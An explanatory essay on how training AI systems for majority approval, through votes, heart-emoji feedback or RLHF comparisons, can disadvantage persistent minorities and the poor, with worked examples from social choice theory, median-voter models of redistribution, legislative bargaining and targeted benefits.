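# When AI Trained for Majority Approval Disadvantages Minorities and the Poor

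## What it means to train an AI for majority approval

Developers can teach an AI system how to behave by rewarding it when people like what it does. If the reward grows with the number of people who approve, the system learns to choose whatever most people approve of. A majority-approval objective is a training goal that rewards a system for the votes, approvals or wins in pairwise comparisons its choices receive from people. Such goals shape how chatbots talk, and researchers have also used them to design rules for dividing money.

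Training an AI for majority approval is attractive because developers no longer have to decide on their own what counts as good behaviour. But a choice that pleases most people can leave the rest badly off, a problem that economists and political theorists have long studied in elections. Their work applies fairly directly to AI. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, the theorists' name for any rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome. Here, a minority is any group that loses the vote on a question. It may differ from the majority in income, identity or opinion, so the rich can be a minority too.

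### How approval gets into training

The simplest method is an actual vote between two policies. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI to write the rule for dividing the proceeds of an investment game. Players tried two rival rules and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The researchers trained the AI to win as many votes as possible from simulated players that had learned to imitate the human ones.

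Approval ratings are cheaper to collect because they can come from ordinary use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's replies. Meta trained one model to predict which replies would earn a heart, then trained the chatbot to write replies that scored well on this prediction and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts earned 28% more of them. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, and the hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing. Hearts also record approval but not dislike, so counting them is only loosely a majority vote. A reply that one user in twenty loves and the other nineteen dislike can outscore a reply that everyone finds fine.

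Pairwise comparisons are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method for shaping large language models with human judgments. A language model first learns to predict text, so it is apt to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including abuse. Developers then show workers, called annotators, different outputs and ask which is better. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), when several annotators have judged the same outputs, developers combine their answers, for instance by majority. They use the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, and then adjust the language model until it tends to produce outputs that score well.

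Much information can be lost when developers combine annotators' judgments. If annotators split 60 to 40 over two answers, a developer who records only the winner discards the minority's judgments. Recording the percentage preserves the split, at least for the moment. Coyne thinks recording only the winner is defensible when annotators are judging a matter of fact, where disagreement may be mere error. It works much less well for a divided community's standards, because the division is what the developer is trying to measure.

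### The case for majority rule

Majority rule has good arguments behind it, and two of them are theorems. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets a set of demands one might make of any such procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists four. The procedure must handle any mix of votes. It must treat voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing. It must treat the options alike, so that if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too. And it must respond to votes, so that a voter who moves towards an option never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour.

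The theorem also implies that anyone who wants to shield a minority from the majority has to give up at least one of the four conditions. Giving a vulnerable group extra votes breaks the equal treatment of voters. Requiring a two-thirds vote for any change breaks the equal treatment of options, since the status quo then survives with little more than a third of the votes. Neither breach is outrageous, and juries deliberately favour one option when they presume innocence.

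In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) asked which voting rule a person would want if they had no idea what future votes would be about. He imagined a committee whose members decide independently, each as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it. In a committee of five under simple majority, each member gets their way 11 times in 16. This falls to 10 in 16 if a proposal needs four votes, and to about 8.5 in 16 if it needs all five. Members get their way less often under stricter rules because a few people can block what most want, and under laxer rules because a few can impose what most reject. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, then proved that for a committee of any size, simple majority is the one rule that minimises a typical member's chance of being on the losing side. Economists call this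 the Rae–Taylor theorem.

The advantage is small in a large electorate. If 1,001 people vote as if by coin toss, any one of them sides with the winner about 51% of the time. Still, this picture of politics is reassuring, because everyone wins about half the time and different people lose each vote.

### When the same people always lose

Now suppose a town of 100 people makes ten yes-or-no decisions by majority vote. The same 30 residents vote together each time, and the other 70 always want the opposite, so the 30 lose all ten votes.

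The theorem's conclusion still holds in this case. Someone picked at random from the town has a 70% chance of belonging to the larger group, and so can expect seven wins in ten. If the town let the 30 decide three of the ten questions, in proportion to their numbers, that average would fall to 5.8. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, note that the welfare argument for majority rule holds even when people's votes move together, provided that everyone has the same amount at stake. But the random person's average no longer describes any actual resident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, the argument assumes that people don't know how often they will be in the majority, and after a few votes the 30 know that they never will be.

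Each of the 30 has one vote, like everybody else, but it has never affected the result. They are a persistent minority, a group that loses on most questions because its members' preferences consistently differ from the majority's in the same way. The encyclopedia gives the example of Indigenous peoples living within larger societies. This can happen even when the majority sincerely tries to treat the group well, because the group may never agree with the majority's idea of good treatment. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that defenders of pure majority rule miss the inequality between such a group and the majority because they overlook the power that comes with numbers.

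Coyne observes that losers have more reason to accept majority decisions when there are many votes over a range of issues, because they may win later ones. RLHF involves many votes, but the same annotators or users may lose repeatedly. If one group of annotators differs from the rest over, say, what counts as a respectful answer, it will lose thousands of comparisons for the same reason, and adding more won't help it.

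The fear that a majority will oppress a minority is far older than the theorems. James Madison, in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), worried that a majority with a shared interest would violate other people's rights to serve it. His examples included abolishing debts and dividing property equally, so the minority he had in mind was people with property. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote of the "tyranny of the majority" in *Democracy in America* (1835). The educational site Democracy Web paraphrases him as warning that, unless minorities have rights, a majority can tyrannise much as a single ruler would. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), added that prevailing opinion can suppress dissenters without any law. Koster and colleagues use Tocqueville's phrase about their own method, and accept that it could favour a majority over a minority if others deployed it generally.

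Minority rule is not safe either. Rae points out that one faction can exploit another under other voting rules too, and a powerful few can use a veto to do so. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, treats limits on majorities as essential to modern democracy but warns against lumping them together, since some are outdated and distort political competition.

### Three senses of "disadvantaged"

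People who complain that a majority has disadvantaged them may mean quite different things, and evidence that settles one complaint can leave another untouched.

Being disadvantaged may mean being worse off than under the default, which is what happens when no proposal passes. In politics the default is the status quo, and in training it is the starting model or some fixed behaviour. If a town votes to take £20 from each of 30 residents and share it among the other 70, the 30 are disadvantaged in this sense.

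When the minority say they are disadvantaged, they may mean that they are worse off than under another feasible rule. Suppose the town receives a grant of £1,000, and the 70 people in the majority vote to give themselves £13 each and the other 30 people £3 each. Everyone is better off than with no grant, but the 30 each get £7 less than the £10 they would have received under a rule requiring equal shares. The alternative must be feasible, because almost any outcome looks bad compared with a rule that nobody could have put into practice.

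Or they may mean that the group is repeatedly outvoted. This needn't cost its members any money. The majority could fund the group's schools generously and still decide, every year, what those schools teach. The harm is never having a say that affects the outcome. People can suffer it even if they are well off, and can avoid it even if they are desperately poor.

A developer might show that every group of users prefers the trained chatbot to the untrained one. That would answer the complaint that training made the chatbot worse for some groups. It would not show whether combining the same feedback differently would have served some group much better, or whether that group's judgments ever affected the result.

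### How much people care

A vote records which side someone is on, but not preference intensity, meaning how much they gain or lose from the outcome. Suppose a town votes on whether to scrap its evening bus. Seventy residents never ride it and would each save £10 a year. The other thirty depend on it to get home from work, and each would end up £50 worse off. The town scraps the bus by 70 votes to 30, for a total gain of £700 and a total loss of £1,500. These 30 residents may be in the minority only on this question and win as often as anyone else on others.

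Rae knew about the problem but set it aside as intractable, assuming that every issue mattered equally to everyone. Without that assumption, the welfare argument for majority rule changes. According to the *Social Choice Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that total welfare is then highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. In the bus case, the riders' votes would count five times as much, and the bus would stay.

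It is hard to find out how much a decision matters to people, because they have every reason to exaggerate when asked. Schmitz and Tröger prove that, for choices between two options where no money changes hands, a rule that treats voters alike and makes honesty each voter's best policy whatever the others do must ignore how strongly people feel. Among such rules, majority rule is often still the best, for instance when one person's strong feeling makes it more likely that others feel the same way. It can stop being the best when the decision tends to affect members of the minority more strongly than members of the majority. A rule that tosses a coin unless the majority is large enough may then be better for everyone, judged before they know which side they will be on.

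Majority voting can sometimes reflect how strongly people care, because voting in real elections takes effort and people who care more are more likely to make it. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan show in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* that when voting is voluntary and takes effort, a large election under majority rule picks the option with the higher total welfare. This mostly doesn't carry over to RLHF, because an annotator who works through an assigned batch answers every comparison, whether or not the outcome matters to them. Heart emojis are voluntary and might carry some information about intensity, but only about delight. A user badly hurt by a reply can only withhold a heart, just as an indifferent user might.

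### Why the poorest are a separate case

The poor often aren't a minority, since in most countries more people earn below the average income than above it. Koster and colleagues use this point to defend their experiment, arguing that a method that follows the majority is less likely to override the interests of the disadvantaged when they outnumber the advantaged. In their game, however, three of the four players were disadvantaged, with identical endowments, so whatever suited the majority could suit the poorer players too.

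Real income distributions include a middle group. Suppose the town has 40 well-off residents, 45 in the middle and 15 who are very poor, and the middle and the poor vote together to tax the well-off and spend the money on university fees. The poorest are on the winning side, but if few of their children go to university, they receive almost nothing, and far less than a cash payment would have given them. Their complaint is that another feasible rule would have done much more for them, even though they aren't a persistent minority and may be slightly better off than under the default.

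A prosperous religious group that loses every vote on schooling has the opposite problem, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. The question of whether approval training is bad for minorities therefore has to be split into three: when it leaves a group worse off than under the default, when it leaves the group worse off than under another feasible rule, and when it makes the same people lose repeatedly.

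## How the median voter sets redistribution, and what the poorest get

When middle-income and poor voters together outvote the well-off, the middle-income voters tend to decide how much is redistributed. The Scottish economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why a voter in the middle can have this power. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, used the idea to model how much a majority will take from the rich. A simple version of their model can be solved by hand to find exactly how much the poorest receive, and we can compare that amount with what they would get under other rules.

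### Why the middle voter wins

Suppose five residents are voting on how much to spend on a park. Their favourite amounts are £0, £10, £20, £50 and £100 a head, and each likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite. £20 beats any larger amount because the three residents who want £20 or less vote for it, and it beats any smaller amount because the three who want £20 or more vote for it. An option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. The resident who wants £20 is the median voter, with as many people wanting less as wanting more.

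If the resident who wants the most spending wanted £1,000 instead of £100, the town would still spend £20, because that resident already votes for the larger amount every time. The average of the five residents' preferred amounts would rise from £36 to £216, but the average does not affect the result.

Black proved that the median voter's favourite wins under conditions that Aldrich sets out in *Duncan Black*. Voters must have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. They must vote on two options at a time. Anyone must also be free to propose any option, since otherwise the median voter's favourite might never come to a vote.

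Preferences aren't always single-peaked. Suppose three residents are choosing between no swimming pool, a cheap one and a good one. The first wants to spend as little as possible. The second likes the cheap pool best and the good one next. The third wants a good pool, but would rather have none than a cheap one. Two of the three then prefer no pool to a cheap one, two prefer a cheap pool to a good one, and two prefer a good pool to none, so whatever the town picks, a majority would rather have something else.

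Black's conclusion also requires the options to lie along a single line. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) points out that it does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. If the town voted on the size of its park and who should pay for it as one package, there might be no Condorcet winner.

### A flat tax and an equal payment

A government can tax and pay different people in many ways, but economists have reduced redistribution to one dimension by restricting the options. In the Meltzer–Richard model, everyone pays the same share of their earnings in tax, and the government divides the revenue equally among them. Because the budget has to balance, the tax rate determines the payment, so voters only have to choose the tax rate.

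Romer (1975), in *Individual welfare, majority voting, and the properties of a linear income tax*, showed when people who can choose how much to work would have single-peaked preferences over such a tax. Roberts (1977), in *Voting over income tax schedules*, showed that the person with the median income can decide the result even when preferences are not single-peaked. Meltzer and Richard drew heavily on this work to explain why governments had grown.

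Suppose the tax is 50% and the mean income is 80, so everyone receives 40. Someone who earns 30 pays 15 and gains 25, while someone who earns 200 pays 100 and loses 60. Anyone who earns less than the mean gets back more than they pay. A few very high incomes usually pull the mean above the median, so a majority of voters stand to gain from some redistribution.

Meltzer and Richard object that this argument predicts too much redistribution. If tax had no effect on how hard people worked, the majority would have no reason to stop before all incomes were equal. In their model, people work less as the tax rises, which shrinks the total to be shared, and voters take this into account.

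### The median voter's choice

The calculation is easiest if earnings respond to tax with a constant elasticity, e, so that when the share of their earnings that people keep falls by 1%, their earnings fall by about e%. The simple version also assumes no income effects, meaning that the equal payment doesn't change how much people work.

If the tax rate t rises by one percentage point, a voter who earns y pays an extra 0.01 × y in tax. If nobody changed how much they worked, the payment would rise by 0.01 × Y, where Y is the mean income. But people now keep less of what they earn, so mean income falls by about e/(1 − t) per cent, and the lost tax revenue cuts the payment by 0.01 × Y × e × t/(1 − t). The voter also works slightly less, but this makes almost no difference to their wellbeing, because the last hour's pay was only just worth the effort.

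The voter wants a higher tax as long as the payment rises by more than their own tax bill. Their favourite rate is the one at which the two are equal:

y = Y − Y × e × t/(1 − t)

Dividing by Y and rearranging gives:

t/(1 − t) = (1 − y/Y)/e

Poorer voters therefore want a higher tax, and voters with the mean income or more want none. Since voters' preferred tax rates are ordered by income, the median voter is the person with the median income. In this version, a higher tax reduces everyone's earnings by the same proportion, so y/Y is the same at any tax rate.

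Suppose that e is 0.4, that mean income would be 100 with no tax, and that median income is 80% of the mean. The right-hand side is 0.2/0.4, or one half, so the median voter chooses a tax of one third. People work less at this rate, and mean income falls to about 85. The tax takes a third of that, which gives each person a payment of about 28. An AI system trained to propose a tax rate that no other rate could beat in a majority vote would also propose one third.

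The median voter ends up with less money than before. They earn 68 instead of 80, pay 23 in tax and receive 28, which leaves about 74 to spend. They prefer this because they work less, and the effort they save makes them better off overall by the equivalent of about 3.6.

A person with no income would choose a much higher tax rate. They pay no tax, so they want the largest payment possible. With y at zero, the formula gives a rate of 0.71. Mean income would fall to about 61, and everyone would receive about 43. A higher rate would shrink the payment because earnings would fall too fast.

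That proposal would lose badly. Against a tax of one third, only people who would earn less than about 53 without any tax would vote for it. It would even lose to no tax at all, since the median voter would rather keep their full income of 80 than work under a 71% rate.

These results depend a good deal on e, and 0.4 is towards the high end of the usual estimates. If e were 0.25, the median voter would choose a tax of 44%, which would pay everyone about 38. A person with no income would choose 80%, which would pay everyone about 53.

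Meltzer and Richard's original model is more general. It allows a wide range of preferences over consumption and leisure, and the payment itself leads people to work less, and some to stop working altogether. The median voter still weighs their own tax against the change in the payment, but has another reason to keep the tax low, because a larger payment now reduces earnings too. The model gives a simple formula only if the elasticities are constant. In that case, the tax rises whenever mean income rises relative to the median, and Meltzer and Richard expect the same if the elasticities change only a little.

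The original model also doesn't need single-peaked preferences. It follows Roberts in requiring only that the tax never changes who earns more than whom. Then, if someone prefers the higher of two tax rates, everyone poorer prefers it too. A vote between two rates therefore splits the electorate at some level of income, and the side that includes the median voter has the majority.

### What the poorest get

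In the example, the person with no income receives 28 and would have nothing without the tax. The money comes from people with higher incomes. Everyone who would earn more than about 92 without the tax loses from it, and they are fewer than half of the voters. Majority rule here leaves a rich minority worse off than under the default of no tax.

The poorest get 28, which is 15 less than the 43 that was feasible. The median voter, who earns 80% of the mean, chooses the tax that suits their own income without weighing the needs of the poorest. Everyone then gets the same payment. The poorest gain a lot, but only when their interests happen to align with the median voter's.

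How much they get depends on how far the median falls below the mean. With e at 0.4 and mean income at 100 before tax, the median voter's choices are as follows:

| Median income as a share of the mean | Tax rate | Payment to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 38 |
| 80% | 33% | 28 |
| 90% | 20% | 18 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, the median voter would get back exactly what they paid at any tax rate. But a tax would also lead them to work and earn less, and they would value the saved effort less than the lost earnings. They therefore vote for no tax, even if a tax would help destitute people enormously. This is more likely where the poor are a small group. Suppose 80 people in a town earn 120 each and 20 people earn 20 each. The mean is 100 and the median is 120, so the majority would lose from redistribution and votes against it. The poor do better in a society with a few very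 rich people, because the majority there also stands to gain from redistribution.

If the poorest lose income, perhaps to people at the top, while the median and mean incomes stay the same, the median voter's calculation doesn't change. The tax stays at one third and the payment at 28, although the poorest now need the payment more. Their votes can't reflect that greater need, because they were already voting for the higher tax every time.

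The poorest do worse if nobody else gains the income they lose. Suppose the poorest fifth lose 25 each on average, so that the mean falls from 100 to 95. The median voter still earns 80, but this is now 84% of the mean, so they have less to gain from redistribution. They cut the tax to 28%, and the payment falls from about 28 to under 24. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2006) prove in *Fairness and Direct Democracy* that, in this kind of model with selfish voters, greater poverty below the median reduces the tax and higher incomes among the very rich raise it. The poorest therefore get more from redistribution when the very rich gain income than when they themselves lose it.

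This result assumes that voters are selfish. Dhami and al-Nowaihi also consider voters who dislike being either much better or much worse off than others. The median voter then chooses a higher tax than a selfish one would. If these feelings are strong enough, the tax rises when the poor become poorer. Dhami and al-Nowaihi argue that this better fits the United States, where social spending grows as a share of the economy in recessions. But the poorest still don't decide how much they get, which now depends on how much the median voter minds inequality as well as on the median voter's own finances.

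Meltzer and Richard note that almost everyone would prefer a different tax from the one that wins, which may be why a tax can last for years while most citizens criticise it. The poorest think it is too low, the rich think it is too high, and they can't agree on a replacement.

### Who counts as a voter

If only some people can vote, the decisive voter is the one with the median income among them. Meltzer and Richard's model covers this case and more extreme ones, such as a dictatorship, because it requires only that one person's preference determine the tax. A dictator with an above-average income would choose no redistribution.

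Suppose only the richest half of the population in the example can vote. The median voter is then richer than three quarters of the whole population. If that person earns 120 before tax, which is above the mean, they choose no redistribution. If the vote is extended to the richest 80%, the new median voter is richer than 60% of the population and earns, say, 90. They choose a tax of 20%, and everyone receives about 18, including the poorest fifth, who still can't vote. When the poorest fifth get the vote too, the median voter earns 80, and the payment rises to 28.

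Each of the poorest gains 10 from the last extension of the vote. They gain because their numbers lower the median income among voters. How poor they are makes no difference, since the same number of new voters earning 75 each would have lowered the median just as far. If a country extends the vote to a group whose incomes are distributed like those of existing voters, the model implies no change in the tax.

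Meltzer and Richard use this to explain part of the growth of government in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. As countries gradually dropped wealth and income requirements for voting, the decisive voter moved down the income distribution. Meltzer and Richard trace the idea to Tocqueville, who connected the level of taxes and spending with the spread of the franchise and the distribution of wealth. They suggest that public pensions later had a similar effect by increasing the number of retired people who would vote for taxes on wages.

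Once every adult votes, the poorest can't shift the decisive vote to anyone below the population's median income, however well organised they are. If poor people stay at home on election day, though, the decisive vote can move back to someone richer. A two-thirds rule would also make someone other than the median voter decisive.

### What depends on which assumption

The poorest get less redistribution than they want because taxes reduce work. If e were zero, the median voter and the person with no income would both choose a tax of 100%, and everyone would receive 100. As e rises, the two disagree more about how much lost income to accept, because only the median voter has earnings to lose. If people hardly respond to taxes, then majority rule should serve the poorest rather well in this model.

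The median voter gets exactly what they want because the agenda is open. Suppose instead that only the person with no income can propose a tax, and that there will be no tax if voters reject the proposal. Voters would reject a 71% tax, but 60% would pass because the median voter would narrowly prefer it to no tax. The payment would then be about 42, nearly the most that any tax can fund. If the voters and their preferences stayed the same but only a rich person could make proposals, that person would make none, and the poorest would get nothing.

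The vote has a definite winner because the tax is flat. Ivanov (2022), in *Borda-optimal taxation of labour income*, notes that there may be no Condorcet winner if voters can choose among tax schedules of any shape. A majority can often gain by changing a schedule to take a little more from some minority, and a different majority can then do the same. Researchers who drop the flat-tax assumption but keep enough structure to get a winner find that the middle benefits. Kramer and Snyder found that when self-interested voters can choose varying rates, the majority's schedule favours people with middle incomes at the expense of the poor and the rich. Bohn and Stuart, in *Voting and Nonlinear Taxes in a Stylized Representative Democracy*, suppose that voters elect someone who then sets the taxes that person likes best. A candidate of median productivity beats any other. The winner may tax very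 low earnings at high rates while subsidising extra earnings just below the winner's own income.

The most important assumption for the poorest is that everyone receives the same payment, which can't be negative. If a majority could aim benefits at its own members, the median voter would have little reason to include the poorest, who receive 28 in the example because the median voter can't get 28 unless they get it too. If the payment could be negative, a median voter with an above-average income would vote to charge everyone an equal sum and spend the money on topping up wages, leaving the poorest worse off than with no tax.

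## What changes when benefits can be aimed at chosen groups

In the Meltzer–Richard model, everyone receives an equal payment, which ties the interests of the poorest to those of the median voter. Real governments often depart from this by paying pensions to the old, subsidising students and giving tax relief to homeowners. In *Testing Theories of Redistribution*, Huber, Machtei and Stephens (2023) list the flat-rate benefit as one of several assumptions behind a model that looks simpler than it is.

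In the earlier example, a tax of one third paid everyone about 28. If a majority could exclude the poorest fifth from the payments, the same tax would pay everyone else about 35. The vote to exclude them would pass by 80 to 20.

### Dividing a fixed sum

Majority rule with no restriction on who gets what is easiest to follow if we leave out taxes and work. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have £300 to divide by majority vote, and each cares only about their own share. An equal split gives them £100 each, but Ana and Ben can outvote Cara and take £150 each. Cara can then offer Ana £200 and keep £100 for herself. Ana and Cara both prefer this division, which leaves Ben with nothing.

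Any division can be outvoted, because at least one person has some money and the other two can vote to take it and share it. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and the votes can cycle. Giving Ana £200 and Cara £100 loses to giving Ben £100 and Cara £200. That loses to giving Ana £100 and Ben £200, which loses to the original division. The same is true of larger groups, since 99 people can always agree to divide the hundredth person's share.

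The circle gives losers some protection. Someone with nothing will accept a small offer, so they are an attractive partner for anyone who wants to overturn the current deal. But this helps them only if there is another vote and someone makes a new proposal.

### What the proposer keeps

Legislatures do pass budgets, so something must stop the circle. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a legislature in which a randomly picked member proposes a division, which the others can only accept or reject. If a majority rejects it, the members pick a new proposer at random. Members may dislike waiting, so a pound in the next round is worth δ pounds now, where δ is 1 for a perfectly patient member.

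Before anyone knows who will propose, each of n members can expect 1/n of the money on average. Someone who helps to defeat a proposal can therefore look forward to δ/n, and will accept any offer at least that large. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides their own. They buy exactly that many, offer the other members nothing, and keep this share:

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

With three patient members, the proposer keeps two thirds of the benefits, one partner gets one third, and the third member gets nothing. With five, the proposer keeps 60%, two partners get 20% each, and two members get nothing. In a very large legislature, the proposer keeps about half of the benefits, and nearly half of the members get nothing. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, in an experimental study also called *Bargaining in Legislatures*, point out that these predictions depend on the ban on amendments, and that the formal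 rules for making and voting on proposals affect who gets what.

A member who is left out is worse off than under the default only if they helped raise the money, for instance by paying £100 in tax.

In the model, proposers choose their partners at random, so over many rounds everyone averages the same amount. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben always choose each other. Cara then gets money only when she is the proposer, and her average falls from £100 to £60. Because her prospects are worse, she would accept £60 for her vote, while Ana and Ben would each hold out for £120. A purely selfish proposer would therefore buy Cara's vote rather than an ally's. Selfish bargaining leaves someone out each time, but the majority needs another reason to stick together and leave out the same person every time, such as a shared religion or a dislike of the outsider.

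Politicians seem to treat their coalition partners less ruthlessly than the model implies. According to *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, studies of coalition governments have found that parties share out ministries roughly in proportion to the votes each one contributes. The prime minister's party doesn't take the outsized share that the model gives to proposers. This pattern, known as Gamson's law, applies only within the coalition, and parties outside it still get no ministries.

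### Why the middle might gain

Ana, Ben and Cara are interchangeable, so their bargaining doesn't show which income group will lose. In *Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution*, Stigler (1970) proposed that public spending mainly benefits the middle classes, while the poor and the rich pay a considerable part of the taxes that fund it. He credited the idea to the economist Aaron Director. IREF, a European think tank, calls this an anomaly in *Aaron Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution*, because the poor and the middle classes together have enough votes to tax the rich and keep the proceeds.

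The middle has an advantage if the poor and the rich find it hard to ally with each other, because each then needs the middle to form a majority, and the middle can side with whoever offers more. That difficulty is plausible when politics runs along a single left-right line, but nothing rules out a deal between the poor and the rich when money can be divided freely. *Still a Director's Law?*, a survey of the research, argues that the median-voter reasoning behind the law holds only under strong and unrealistic assumptions, and that other patterns are equally plausible.

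Some recent American evidence favours Director. In *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution*, Boskin, Elnahal and Zhang (2024) followed each income fifth of the population in every US state for a quarter of a century. They used events such as swings in world commodity prices to isolate changes in income that tax policy hadn't caused. When a fifth's share of income before taxes and benefits fell, taxes and benefits offset part of the loss, and the offset was largest for the middle fifth. The middle also tended to benefit when other groups gained or lost income, which Boskin and colleagues attribute to a "greedy median voter". The pattern was much the same whichever party was in power.

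These results are about how policy responds to changes in income. The poorest could still receive the most help overall, so the results support only part of Director's claim. Spending totals are rougher evidence. A *City Journal* essay arguing against middle-class benefits reports that in 2025 the US government spent 8.5% of national income on Social Security and Medicare, its main programmes for the old, and 4.9% on benefits for people with low incomes. Only 8% of Social Security payments go to the poorest fifth of pensioners in any year. However, pensioners paid into the scheme when they worked, so the payments aren't pure redistribution.

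### When rich and poor vote together

The poor and the rich can vote the same way when the government provides a service instead of cash. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, consider a service such as schooling that people can also buy privately, where voters decide the quality of the public version. Rich households that use private schools get nothing from better public schools and vote against paying for them. Poor households may also vote against the spending if they need the money more urgently for food or rent. The middle-income households that use the public schools want to spend more.

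Suppose a town has 25 poor residents, 45 in the middle and 30 who are rich and use private schools. The poor and the rich together could defeat a proposal to raise school spending by 55 votes to 45, even though the middle is the largest group and includes the person with the median income. Preferences here needn't be single-peaked, because a rich household that would use excellent public schools may prefer no public schools to mediocre ones. Epple and Romano find that in one type of case the voter with the median income still decides the outcome. In the other, a poorer voter decides, if a stable outcome exists. Public schools then still serve mainly the middle, but spend less on them than someone with the median income would choose.

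Californians voted twice in 2000 on making it easier for school districts to borrow. Districts needed approval from two thirds of local voters. A proposal to lower this to half narrowly failed in March, and one to lower it to 55% passed in November. Brunner and Ross (2009), in *Is the Median Voter Decisive?*, reasoned that people would vote according to how much they expected districts to spend under each rule. If richer people always want to spend more on schools, the decisive voter would be at the 50th percentile of income under the first proposal and at the 45th under the second. In each district, the change in support between the two votes should then depend on the income gap between those percentiles.

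The gap between the 35th and 40th percentiles was a better predictor, which suggests that the decisive voter was poorer than the median. The decisive voter also seemed to be poorer in districts with more rich households that had little use for public schools. Only about 3% of all households had children in private school, so most of the opposition among the rich probably came from people with no children at home. However, Corcoran and Evans (2010), in *Income Inequality, the Median Voter, and the Support for Public Education*, followed American school districts from 1970 to 2000 and found that spending rose when inequality reduced the median voter's share of the tax bill, as the ordinary median-voter model implies.

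The poor don't necessarily do well when they win such a vote. They avoid a tax rise, but they don't get the money the town would have spent on schools, and they may be left with worse schools and unable to afford an alternative.

### Benefits as insurance

A majority of workers may vote to support people without jobs because they could lose their own. Moene and Wallerstein (2001), in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution*, built this motive into a model with three groups: people who never work, ordinary wage earners who sometimes lose their jobs, and high earners who never do. Employed wage earners include the median earner, so their preferences decide the tax.

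Suppose the town has 20 people without earnings, 17 of them permanently and three between jobs. Another 60 are employed wage earners who make 80 each, and 20 are high earners who make 160 each, so the average among earners is 100. All benefits go to people without earnings, and wage earners expect to be out of work 5% of the time. If taxes don't discourage work and people are moderately averse to risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), wage earners prefer a tax of 9.3%, which pays each person without earnings about 37.

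Suppose inequality rises, with wages falling to 60 and high earnings rising to 220, so the average is still 100. Insurance becomes a better bargain for wage earners, because high earners pay a larger share of its cost. But wage earners are poorer, and feel less able to give up pay now to insure against losing their jobs later. With this much aversion to risk, the second effect is stronger, so their preferred tax falls to 8.2% and the benefit falls from 37 to about 33. Each of the 17 people who never work loses as much as each of the three between jobs, although the town as a whole is no poorer.

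The result reverses if benefits go only to people in work. Such benefits no longer insure anyone against losing a job, and only move money from high earners to other workers, who want more of this when their wages fall. Rising inequality then increases support for redistribution, as in the Meltzer–Richard model, but people without earnings get nothing.

Moene and Wallerstein also let voters choose who receives the benefits. If wages are close enough to the average, a majority wants all the money to go to people without earnings, and no other policy can beat this. If wages are much lower, wage earners want some of the money for themselves, and every policy again loses to some other policy. Moene and Wallerstein get a definite result by assuming either that voters decide one question at a time or that the rich and the poor can't form an alliance. Under either assumption, people without earnings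 receive less as inequality rises.

Data from 18 rich countries between 1980 and 1995 fit the model's main prediction. More unequal countries spent less on insuring people against the loss of income, even after Moene and Wallerstein controlled for unemployment, voter turnout and right-wing government. A typical difference in inequality (one standard deviation) was associated with long-run spending lower by 3.3% of national income, a large difference given an average of about 10%. With so few countries, some other lasting difference between them could explain part of this association.

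### Does targeting the poor backfire?

The poor would do best by receiving all of the benefits if the budget were fixed, but voters influence its size and may cut it if they get nothing back. Korpi and Palme (1998) argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* that countries that aim benefits at the poor reduce poverty and inequality less than countries that include everyone.

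If a fifth of the population is poor, an equal payment to everyone gives the poor a fifth of the budget. Giving them all of it makes them worse off only if the budget then shrinks by more than four fifths. Selfish voters who felt sure they would never be poor would cut it to nothing. In the model in *Is More for the Poor Less for the Poor?* (Gelbach and Pritchett, 2002), a policymaker decides how much of the budget to target, and a majority then decides its size. The best amount of targeting in this model is none, and a policymaker who ignores the politics and targets everything leaves the poor as badly off as they can be.

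Widening the group of recipients can regain support for a benefit. *In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution* (Coady, 2023) describes a model by De Donder and Hindriks in which selfish voters approve a benefit only if it reaches well over half of them. In *A political economy of loose means-testing in targeted social programs*, the poor can gain if some middle-class applicants get the benefit at random, because the chance of getting it gives the middle class a reason to fund it.

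Korpi and Palme found that, among 11 rich democracies in the mid-1980s, those with more universal benefits spent more and had less poverty. Gugushvili and Laenen (2021) review the research since then in *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"*. Lane Kenworthy repeated the comparison and found that the pattern had weakened by the 1990s and was gone by 2005. Denmark had become more selective without redistributing less, while the United States had become more universal as its pension system matured.

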